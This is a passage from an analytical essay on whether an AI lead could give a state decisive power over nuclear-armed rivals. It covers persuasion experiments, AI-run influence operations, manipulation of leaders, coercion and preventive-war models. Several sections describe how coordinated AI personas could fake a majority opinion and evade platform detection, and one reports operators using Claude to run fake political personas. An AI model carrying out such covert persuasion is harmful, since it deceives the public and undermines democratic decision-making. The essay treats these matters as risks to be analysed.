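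*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that chatbots were almost exactly as persuasive as campaign advertisements. It tested 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some watched an advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and others talked to a chatbot that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result conflicts with the finding that chatbots were about four times as effective as advertisements in the 2024 election, and the difference may come from the topics, the instructions or the particular advertisements. If the two are equally persuasive, advertisements are much more useful to an operation competing for people's attention, because they take a minute or less to watch.

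A rich state could afford to buy that attention, but not in secret. At £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, so paying ten million people to have one would cost £28 million, less than the price of a modern fighter jet. Someone would notice a foreign government paying ten million people to discuss politics, so a secret operation has to find people who will listen without being paid.

### What influence operations have achieved

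Reports about influence operations often give measures of output, such as the number of posts or fake accounts. Reach is the number of real people who saw the material. Effect is how much it changed what they believed or did, and is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

Russia's operation during the 2016 American election is one of the few influence operations whose effect researchers have tried to measure. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on social media. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts from these accounts that had appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw far more of the posts than other users. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from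 foreign influence accounts and 106 from national news organisations.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is good evidence that the accounts persuaded few people, but it covers only one part of the operation. Russian military intelligence also stole and leaked Democratic Party emails, which American news organisations reported at length. The accounts mostly broadcast messages, whereas an AI can hold a separate conversation with each person.

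AI has since helped a propaganda site publish more. *Generative Propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using OpenAI's software to rewrite articles from other publications. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study does not show how many of the site's readers changed their minds.

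One DCWeekly story falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million, and some members of the US Congress repeated the claim while debating aid to Ukraine. Congress delayed the aid for months before approving about $61 billion in April 2024. A dispute over security at the Mexican border explains much of the delay, so it is impossible to say whether the yacht story made any difference. But the episode shows that an influence operation can reach politicians without persuading much of the public.

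Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more ambitious system. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University said the company used AI to monitor online debate, build psychological profiles and create realistic personas to spread tailored messages. They also said it had worked on operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan and compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied this account. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to do and perhaps of what it had built, but they contain no independent measurement of how many people it influenced. The researchers did not find that it had run a campaign in the United States.

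AI developers also publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four covert influence operations, including one it calls China's "Cyber Special Operations". People who misuse AI typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to the report. An operation that uses AI to write its posts still has to find an audience for them.

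Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Hackenburg and his colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that secret operations now use AI for two-way conversations with the public. Reports like this may miss the most capable operations, because a state with the world's best AI would presumably run its own model instead of using an account with a foreign company.

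### Personas that create a false majority

Coordinated AI personas might find an audience by joining conversations that people are already having. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Daniel Thilo Schroeder et al., 2026) describes groups of fake people, each with its own identity and memory, that software could run across several platforms with little human help. They would join an online community, take part in ordinary discussions and learn which members had influence. They would then try different versions of a message, see which ones spread, and repeat those in their own words.

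Real members might come to believe that most people like them held the view the operation was promoting. Some would adopt it, and others would keep quiet because they thought they were in the minority. This could work even if no persona won an argument. Schroeder and his colleagues also warn that such operations could fill the internet with text that is later used to train AI models, leading ordinary chatbots to repeat the same claims.

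People sometimes go along with a majority that is wrong. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of several lines matched another in length after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. But when one other person in the room gave the right answer, they made only about a quarter as many mistakes. A state would find it hard to create such unanimity with AI personas on a large platform, where somebody nearly always disagrees. It might manage this in a small group, but it would have to infiltrate thousands of them to affect a country.

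An early version of such an operation already exists. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. The operators kept a structured record of each persona's activity and political views, and used Claude to keep the personas consistent across platforms and languages. They tried to build relationships through the personas over time, which is harder to detect than a sudden flood of identical posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, according to Anthropic, but none of their posts went viral. Nobody measured whether the campaign changed anyone's opinion.

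People would also have no more time to read posts if AI let every government, company and campaigner produce a hundred times as many. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A state trying to change public opinion might therefore gain more from a popular television channel than from a better chatbot.

Existing loyalties are a further obstacle. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. By contrast, Hackenburg and his colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A government might therefore weaken an influence operation more by revealing who is behind it than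 by revealing that AI wrote the messages.

However, influence operations are becoming harder to expose. Platforms have often found fake accounts because they posted identical text or all became active at once. Personas that write differently from one another and post at different times would avoid this kind of detection. They would still need accounts, phone numbers and computers, and a platform that found one persona might trace others through shared equipment. Stricter identity checks would make each account more expensive, but they would also make it harder for real people to post anonymously.

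Defenders can also use AI to persuade people. Waldron reports that chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A government could offer citizens an AI assistant that checks claims, but many might not trust it, particularly those who already distrust the government.

### From changing opinions to disabling a government

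A small effect could decide a close election. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes. If about 39,000 of his voters in the right places had switched sides, he would have lost. If 4% of conversations with Trump voters changed a vote, which is probably generous given the results of the American experiment, an operation would have needed nearly a million such conversations in those three states. It would also have had to hold them shortly before the election and know in advance which states would be close.

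An operation to swing a presidential election would be large but not absurd, and it might give the attacker a friendlier government. But the country could still defend itself, because the new president would command the same armed forces. The president might also be less friendly than the attacker had hoped. And elections are years apart, so there might not be one during a seven-month AI lead.

An influence operation can cause more disruption through the government's response than through the votes it changes. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election. Intelligence documents then described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. Romania reran the whole election the following May. Russia denied involvement, and Romanian journalists reported that a mainstream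 party had paid for part of the campaign. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. The affair led many Romanians to distrust either the election or the court, but the state kept functioning.

Fearon worries more about this kind of distrust than about a disarming nuclear strike. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI's most serious security effects will probably be wider access to weapons of mass destruction and "mass subversion", meaning campaigns that spread distrust until a society can no longer act together, even to deal with AI itself. He thinks individuals and small groups, as well as states, will be able to run these campaigns, and that social media is already having this effect without much help from AI.

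Fearon does not expect anyone to gain complete control of public opinion. He calls the idea of an AI that could quickly make most people believe whatever its owner wanted "fanciful", though such an AI would be almost impossible to resist. He thinks a rise in scepticism and division is more likely, because many groups would be spreading different stories at once.

Fearon's ranking is reasonable if it is based on likelihood. A successful disarming strike would be far worse than a decade of political division, but he thinks a strike is very unlikely to succeed, whereas the division has already begun. There is little evidence on how much influence operations contribute to it. The persuasion experiments measured whether people moved towards a particular opinion, so they are little help in judging whether a flood of conflicting claims makes people stop trusting anyone. Eady and his colleagues looked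 for increased polarisation and found no meaningful link with the Russian posts, but they studied one operation over a few months. Domestic politicians and media may do much more than foreign accounts to divide a country.

Mass subversion would also make a poor wonder weapon. It works slowly, and a rival with a much weaker AI could do the same in return. The attacker could not control where the distrust led, and might end up facing a more aggressive government. A bitterly divided country can still launch its missiles, because only a few people need to follow orders.

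### Manipulating leaders in a crisis

If only a few people decide whether to go to war, a state might do better to target them than millions of voters. It could then spend enormous effort on each person. It could study a president's speeches, friendships and past decisions, then try to influence the president directly or through advisers, donors and favourite journalists.

Hardly any evidence shows whether this would work. None of the persuasion experiments tested political leaders or asked anyone to make a decision about war. Presidents have spent their careers listening to people who want something from them, which may make them harder to persuade than online volunteers. They also have staff who control what they read. But a leader in a crisis may be tired, frightened and short of time, and a single false belief could be enough for the operation to succeed.

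A crude fake can provoke a minister of a nuclear power. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed a fake news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry quickly said the story was false, and nothing more came of it. In September 2024 someone used a much more sophisticated fake to imitate Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, on a video call with Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked odd, politically loaded questions, and ended the call before they got what they wanted.

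These deceptions misled officials about a fact or a person's identity. Persuading a leader to surrender, or to leave an attack unanswered, would be far harder. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence unless it makes possible "highly effective targeted mind control" and one side gets that ability first. He is describing how capable an AI would have to be, and does not claim that such an ability is likely.

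*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the possibility more seriously. It suggests that the United States could use sophisticated propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat, while pressing a series of demands too small to justify nuclear war. It predicts that AI would be very effective at manipulating leaders who have no AI of their own. But leaders with AI advisers would be protected, it argues, because they would trust their own advisers more and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

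The experiments give some reason to doubt that last advantage, because inaccurate claims seemed to persuade participants about as well as accurate ones. An AI adviser could help by checking each claim against satellite images or intelligence reports, which participants in a short chat could not do. None of the experiments tested such an adviser, since each participant talked to only one persuader at a time.

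An adviser would also have to be trustworthy. A rival might tamper with it, and a small country might have to rent one from a company in the state that was trying to manipulate that country. Hackenburg and his colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled such a company could gain the same power. This gives the AI leader a much better chance of influencing countries that depend on its technology than of influencing China, which has its own.

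Even unsuccessful manipulation could make a crisis more dangerous. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 largely through letters and messages passed between their representatives. If leaders expect any letter, recording or telephone call to be an AI-generated trick, they may ignore a genuine offer to back down. This would be a serious problem for the attacker too, because the attacker might need to convince a nuclear-armed rival that an attack was over or had never begun.

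## Could a state turn such an advantage into obedience from its rivals?

A state can bomb a rival's bridge without the rival's cooperation, but to make the rival withdraw its troops or close a laboratory, it needs the rival's government to give the order. *Coercion* means convincing that government that refusing would be worse than complying, and that complying would end the pressure. Better technology mainly helps a state make refusal more damaging.

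The United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better weapons than its enemies, as Sam Winter-Levy points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Weisiger similarly thinks the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than military weakness.

### Bidding with the risk of war

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon likens a nuclear crisis to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can win by accepting more risk of war than its opponent will.

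Suppose a government that holds out in a crisis will either get its way, a gain of V, or end up in a nuclear war, a loss of C. If backing down brings neither gain nor loss, holding out makes sense only while the chance of war is below V/(V + C).

Suppose the United States demands that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. If the United States values winning the dispute at 2 and its losses in a nuclear war at 100, it should accept a risk of war of up to about 2 per cent. Kim Jong Un may believe that if he disarmed he would eventually lose his rule and his life, which is nearly everything he could lose in a war. If winning the dispute matters as much to him as avoiding a war, he should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but this calculation doesn't include economic strength.

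AI could help the United States by reducing its losses in a war. If better targeting and missile defence cut its expected losses by 90 per cent, it could accept a risk of war of about 17 per cent. It would have to cut them by 98 per cent to accept a 50 per cent risk, as Kim could.

Nuclear specialists disagree about how much such reductions matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that a government gains little by destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons. But American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes their threats more believable. If they are right, AI matters more for coercion, because even an imperfect first strike or missile defence would let a state take greater risks in a confrontation.

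A government could also accept more risk in a confrontation if it cared less about its citizens. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author suggests that leaders who have automated their industry, and are safe themselves, may become more willing to risk civilian lives. This would make AI useful for coercion even if it did not improve missile defence.

In a real crisis nobody knows these numbers, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its determination. Both may keep raising the risk because each expects the other to stop.

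### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States got remarkably little from the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs.

The United States had far fewer atomic bombs than most people assumed. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the stockpile held 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of them was ready to use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from a single unit in New Mexico.

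James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would make Soviet leaders easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, he pressed for more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb, and the conference ended without an agreement. That December Stalin agreed to add a few opposition politicians to each government, but the Communists stayed in control.

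In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin.

The bomb may have had some effect. Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946 under American pressure, though historians have found no record of the ultimatum that President Truman later claimed to have sent. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, none of which could carry atomic bombs. Fear of the bomb might explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the American and British aircraft flying food and coal into West Berlin, but the airlift kept the city from falling under Soviet control. Stalin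 ended the blockade in May 1949.

Historians explain these meagre results in several ways. The arsenal was small, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want to start another war and doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), emphasises that Stalin made a point of not seeming frightened, because he expected the Americans to use the bomb to intimidate him. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about going to war but also less willing to compromise.

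If the main problem was the shortage of bombs, a state with a large AI lead might do much better, provided its factories could turn out new weapons quickly. If Holloway is right, a more frightening weapon might make a rival more stubborn. We can't tell from the history which explanation is right, because the United States did not have a large arsenal until after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a country win everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

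### Threats that a rival can cancel

A state can only threaten a rival with a weapon the rival knows about. Stalin knew that the atomic bomb worked, but some of the most valuable advantages AI might provide would disappear once a rival learned of them.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term *clandestine capabilities* for military capabilities that an enemy could counter if it knew about them. Unlike a tank, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy learns enough to repair the flaw. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

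The problem is particularly severe in cyberspace. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that a threat detailed enough to convince the victim also gives the victim enough information to block the attack. A vague threat avoids this, but a state with no such weapon could make the same threat. They conclude that cyber operations are much better for "winning" than for "warning". Nuclear weapons are the reverse, because a government can display its missiles without making them less effective.

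States can sometimes get round this by showing what a weapon does without revealing how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had still found no sign of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. The naval strategist James Holmes recommends this approach more generally in *Article Review 145* (2020), a review of Green and Long's later research. He also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never get to practise with it under realistic conditions.

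Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they might be able to replace it and the rival may struggle to respond. AI could make cyberweapons easier to replace. A state whose models had found 500 serious flaws in a rival's software could use five of them to cut power to one town and keep the other 495. The demonstration would be convincing, and repairing those five flaws would not protect the rival from the rest. But the rival could disconnect its most important systems, which would make many of the remaining flaws useless to the attacker.

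Criminals avoid the disclosure problem by doing the damage first. A gang that has already locked a hospital's files can prove it, and the hospital may pay to get them back. A state could try the same with another country's banks or ports, but a nuclear-armed country could retaliate far more dangerously than a hospital could.

A secret advantage can be especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay consider what could happen when one country tries to break into another's nuclear command system. Their cases include false alarms and failed attacks.

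| What the target notices | The target's system still works | The attacker has compromised the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A break-in it believes it cannot repair | The attacker can bluff, or the target may launch early | The attacker can coerce for a short time, or the target may launch early |
| A break-in it believes it has repaired | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

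War becomes more likely when a cyberattack disables a state's missiles without the state noticing. The target keeps raising the stakes because it thinks its missiles will launch. The attacker knows they won't, so it sees no reason to back down, but it may lose its advantage if it reveals the attack.

The attacker can use the break-in to coerce the target only if the target knows about it and cannot fix its computers in time. Even then, Gartzke and Lindsay expect the opportunity to be brief, and the target can go back on any agreement once it has made the repairs. They think the most dangerous crisis is one between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to get into the weak one's systems and the weak state may be willing to take great risks. However, they assume both governments are fairly rational. A real attacker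 would also have to wonder whether its access still worked, which might make it more cautious.

### Small demands and steady pressure

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a patient state with a large AI lead might try to avoid a nuclear crisis altogether. The state would first build an overwhelming conventional force, which it could display openly because the rival could not quickly counter it. Alongside its propaganda, it would use deniable cyberattacks to slow the rival's industry and weapons research. Then it would demand one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war.

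The auction shows why this might work. Suppose a nuclear war would cost the rival 100, and everything the leading state wants from it is worth 50. If the leading state demanded it all at once, the rival should accept a risk of war of up to 33 per cent rather than give in. If the leading state split it into 50 demands worth 1 each, the rival should accept a risk of only about 1 per cent over each. The rival could give up everything without any single demand seeming worth fighting over.

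Western governments have done something similar in Ukraine. From 2022 they sent rocket launchers, then tanks, then fighter jets, and later allowed Ukraine to fire some of the missiles they supplied into Russia. Russia repeatedly hinted at nuclear retaliation but did not carry it out. The gradual approach let these governments give far more help than they had thought safe at the start, but it did not make Russia stop fighting.

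A rival can defeat this strategy by treating the first demand as the start of a series. If it expects 49 more, the first is worth much more than 1, and the rival has good reason to resist while it is still strong. The leading state could promise to stop after a few concessions, but the rival would struggle to believe it while the leader's advantage was growing every month. Stalin seems to have reasoned this way when he refused to look intimidated.

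Secret sabotage can weaken a rival, but it is also hard to use for coercion. A government that does not know who is sabotaging its factories does not know whose demands it must meet. To get obedience, the attacker eventually has to say what it wants, which gives the victim a strong clue about who is responsible.

Weaker countries can use small steps too. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin when the United States had the atomic bomb and it did not. It closed roads instead of attacking, which left Truman to choose between flying in supplies and starting a war over access to a city. Similarly, a country facing an AI-enabled superpower could seize a ship or disrupt a trade route. Fearon notes that a nuclear power could also respond to pressure on a vital interest by deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons.

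### Where is the nuclear threshold?

The leading state could easily misjudge how much a rival will tolerate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges that a leader might put up with a great deal of harm and then react violently to a minor insult. The decision could depend on domestic politics, personal honour or fear of losing power. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests that the country under attack may not know its own threshold in advance, in which case even perfect spying could not reveal it.

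A rival could announce a threshold, but Mueller points out that the attacker would then know how far it can safely go. A vaguer warning might keep the attacker further from the threshold, but also make an accidental crossing more likely.

Small risks add up over a long campaign of demands. If each demand has a 2 per cent chance of provoking nuclear use, 50 demands have a 64 per cent chance of provoking it at least once. If AI predicted leaders' reactions well enough to cut the risk to 0.2 per cent per demand, the total risk would still be about 10 per cent. It would also be hard to verify that the predictions were that accurate, because there have been so few nuclear crises to test them on.

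Using several kinds of pressure at once makes a misunderstanding more likely. Sabotage meant to slow a weapons factory might spread to a network that carries missile warnings. A large conventional build-up could look like preparation for an invasion, especially if the rival's computers began to fail at the same time. The rival might then conclude that it was facing a disarming strike when the attacker wanted only a trade concession.

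### Which countries could resist?

A large nuclear power could probably refuse any demand that threatened its government or core territory, but it might give way on matters it cared about less. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state take marginal territory even from a nuclear-armed opponent, depending on how much each side wants it. China, which has its own AI, would be in a strong position to resist.

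Russia would be more exposed to slow pressure, since it has almost no AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that its economy and conventional forces would fall further behind until nuclear threats were almost its only source of influence. The paper compares this to the Soviet Union, which the United States never defeated in battle but outspent in an arms race that contributed to its collapse. But that collapse took decades, and the Soviet Union's own economic failures and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also played a large part. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's today, yet he sees real limits on American influence over issues that Russia cares about.

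Small nuclear powers often depend heavily on trade, which gives a stronger state other ways to apply pressure. North Korea relies on China for food and fuel, but China has not persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons, partly because China does not want the regime to collapse. Economic dependence is therefore more useful for winning limited concessions than for making a government surrender what it thinks it needs to survive.

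States without nuclear weapons are much easier to coerce, unless a nuclear-armed ally is willing to defend them. A state with far better AI could threaten to destroy their armed forces without risking its own cities. It could also threaten to cut off the AI services that their companies, hospitals and government offices rely on. Unlike a secret cyberweapon, that threat remains mostly effective once the victim knows about it, because finding another supplier could take months or years.

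Invading such a country would be easier than governing it. An army with excellent drones might take the capital in days, but the occupiers would still need local people to run the courts, collect taxes and keep order. Weisiger suggests that AI could make occupation harder. If people suspected that any message favouring the occupiers was AI propaganda, they might resist more stubbornly and distrust even genuine offers of good terms.

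## Why might a rival act before the advantage is proved?

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive AI lead may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. It would have to decide before anyone knew whether the rival's technology worked, because afterwards it might be too weak to fight.

### Why a rising state's promises do not help

War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that would leave each better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength and determination than its opponent does, and can gain by exaggerating them. Another is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce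 it.

A state close to a breakthrough in AI could offer its rival generous terms in good faith, but once it had the breakthrough, it could demand new terms that the rival was too weak to refuse. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that both of Fearon's causes apply to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem matters more. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that independent companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. An American president who promised restraint would therefore have to bind those companies as well as the government.

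Most changes in power do not cause wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the danger comes from changes that are both large and fast. A rising state can placate its rival for a while by conceding most of what they dispute. These concessions can make up for what the rival stands to lose if the rising state grows stronger slowly. But if it grows stronger all at once, it cannot concede enough beforehand, and the rival will not believe that the concessions will continue afterwards.

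Powell found the same mechanism behind two other causes of war. One is a large advantage to striking first. A state that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. A cyberattack that works only as a surprise could create this problem. The other is bargaining over a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A modern one might be the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

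### A worked example

Two states are dividing something worth 1 per period. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the current period makes up a tenth of the total value and future periods the rest. A war would settle the division for good and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 10 per cent chance after its rival's breakthrough. All the values below are averages per period.

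Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state.

To keep the peace, the most the rising state can do is hand over everything in the current period. Later it will concede only the minimum, which is what the declining state could get by fighting at that point. After the breakthrough, that would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If the breakthrough is certain, peace is therefore worth at most:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

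This is much less than 0.4, so the declining state attacks. If there is no breakthrough, the declining state can still insist on 0.4 in every later period. When the probability of a breakthrough is q, peace is worth at most:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.46 − 0.36q

War looks better once q, the chance that the rival's project succeeds, is more than one in six, so a government could be 80 per cent sure that the project would fail and still have a reason to attack.

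That threshold is low, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the breakthrough comes either before the next period or never, so the declining state has no later chance to strike before it. A government that expected clear warning would do better to wait. The second is that the rising state concedes as little as it can in later periods. In Powell's own calculation, it can concede everything except what it could win by fighting, which would leave the declining state with 0.2 per period after a breakthrough. War is then the better choice for the declining state only if the chance of a breakthrough is more than two in three.

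A slower change can remove the incentive to attack, even if the declining state ends up just as weak. If its chance of winning fell from 50 to 10 per cent over eight periods, by 5 percentage points each time, the rising state could prevent a war by conceding 85 per cent of the stake in the first period and 5 points less in each later one, down to 50 per cent in the eighth. After that it would not have to concede anything.

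Pruet and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. A country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, but a much stronger reason if AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at others. A country might then suddenly lose power in cyberspace while the military balance elsewhere hardly changed.

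Nuclear weapons change the calculation. Suppose losses from war are 2 per period instead of 0.1, to represent nuclear retaliation. Fighting now is then worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 to the declining state, whereas peace is worth 0.1 even if the breakthrough is certain and the state later loses everything. In this example, any war losses above 0.4 per period remove the incentive to attack.

This result assumes that the worst outcome of peace is losing the whole stake. Leaders who expected the winner to destroy their country or kill them might value that future at −2 per period, which would make peace worth −1.7 and war look slightly better again. IAPS examines the premise that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, the threat of nuclear retaliation would be less reassuring than it is in ordinary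 disputes.

The state that makes the breakthrough also has a commitment problem, because its lead will not last. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 50 per cent chance once its rival catches up. With the original war cost of 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.8 to the leading state, while peace is worth at most 0.46. The leading state would also know that its technology worked, and might be able to use that technology to limit the rival's retaliation.

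Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND compared three scenarios for preventive attack in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). They thought war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state may also do neither, as when the United States let its atomic monopoly end in 1949 without attacking.

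Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The example can therefore show which situations are more dangerous, but not whether a government in one of them will attack.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

A leader has to guess every number in the example. A government that wrongly puts the chance of a breakthrough at 30 per cent has the same reason to attack as one whose estimate is right. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that the risk of war depends less on how fast a country is approaching AGI, and what AGI would do, than on what leaders believe about both.

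Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant route from an AI race to a war, but he gives several reasons why it might not happen. Leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large, and a war between great powers is obviously a large one. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. Attacking those companies would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

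*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND newsletter, argues that a government is unlikely to learn enough about a rival's AI to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This uncertainty is a good reason to wait, but it may make leaders more willing to attack if they think that waiting for reliable intelligence means losing their last chance to act.

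Even accurate warnings about powerful AI could therefore make war more likely. The newsletter Import AI draws this dilemma from Burdette and Demelash's paper. If experts tell leaders that AGI will transform the world, the leaders may become more afraid of losing the race, but keeping them uninformed has obvious dangers too. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. AI companies also have a financial reason to make their technology sound decisive, since this helps attract investors, and foreign intelligence services can hear the same claims.

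### Is a slow race or a fast one more dangerous?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but not how close their rivals are to it. She draws on Robert Jervis's idea of the *security dilemma*, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The problem is worse when others cannot tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence. Kreps points out that nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, because much progress is hidden in code, data and private computers.

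She concludes that a faster race could be safer if it is also more open, because it would shorten this period of uncertainty. AGI might then help governments avoid war by simulating crises to show leaders how an opponent could misread their next move. Countries could run their own systems but agree on how to test them and report the results.

Her comparison with the early nuclear age does not entirely support this. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a period of deep uncertainty, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the atomic bomb already existed, and governments misjudged one another's plans throughout those years even though they knew it worked. If AGI is similar, reaching it sooner might start the most dangerous period instead of ending it.

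In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that the speed of change is dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, whereas AI might change the balance of power in weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage also expects companies and governments in a hurry to neglect safety and security. He fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene.

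Kreps and Brundage also have very different timetables. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A race that Kreps would call fast might still be slower than the one Brundage expects.

If each year of uncertainty carries a 2 per cent risk of war, the total risk over 20 years is 33 per cent. Cutting the period to five years reduces the total to about 10 per cent, provided the yearly risk stays the same. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to about 8 per cent, the total over five years is about the same as it would have been over 20.

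Powell's work gives a reason to expect the yearly risk to rise, because a faster race could make the change in power more abrupt. Openness might offset that by showing a government that its rival is not as far ahead as it feared. But Kreps admits that states have an incentive to hide their progress, since a state that reveals its abilities while its rival does not may be at a disadvantage. Her case for speed therefore depends on openness that a fierce race would make harder to achieve.

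### How Soviet leaders reacted to "Star Wars"

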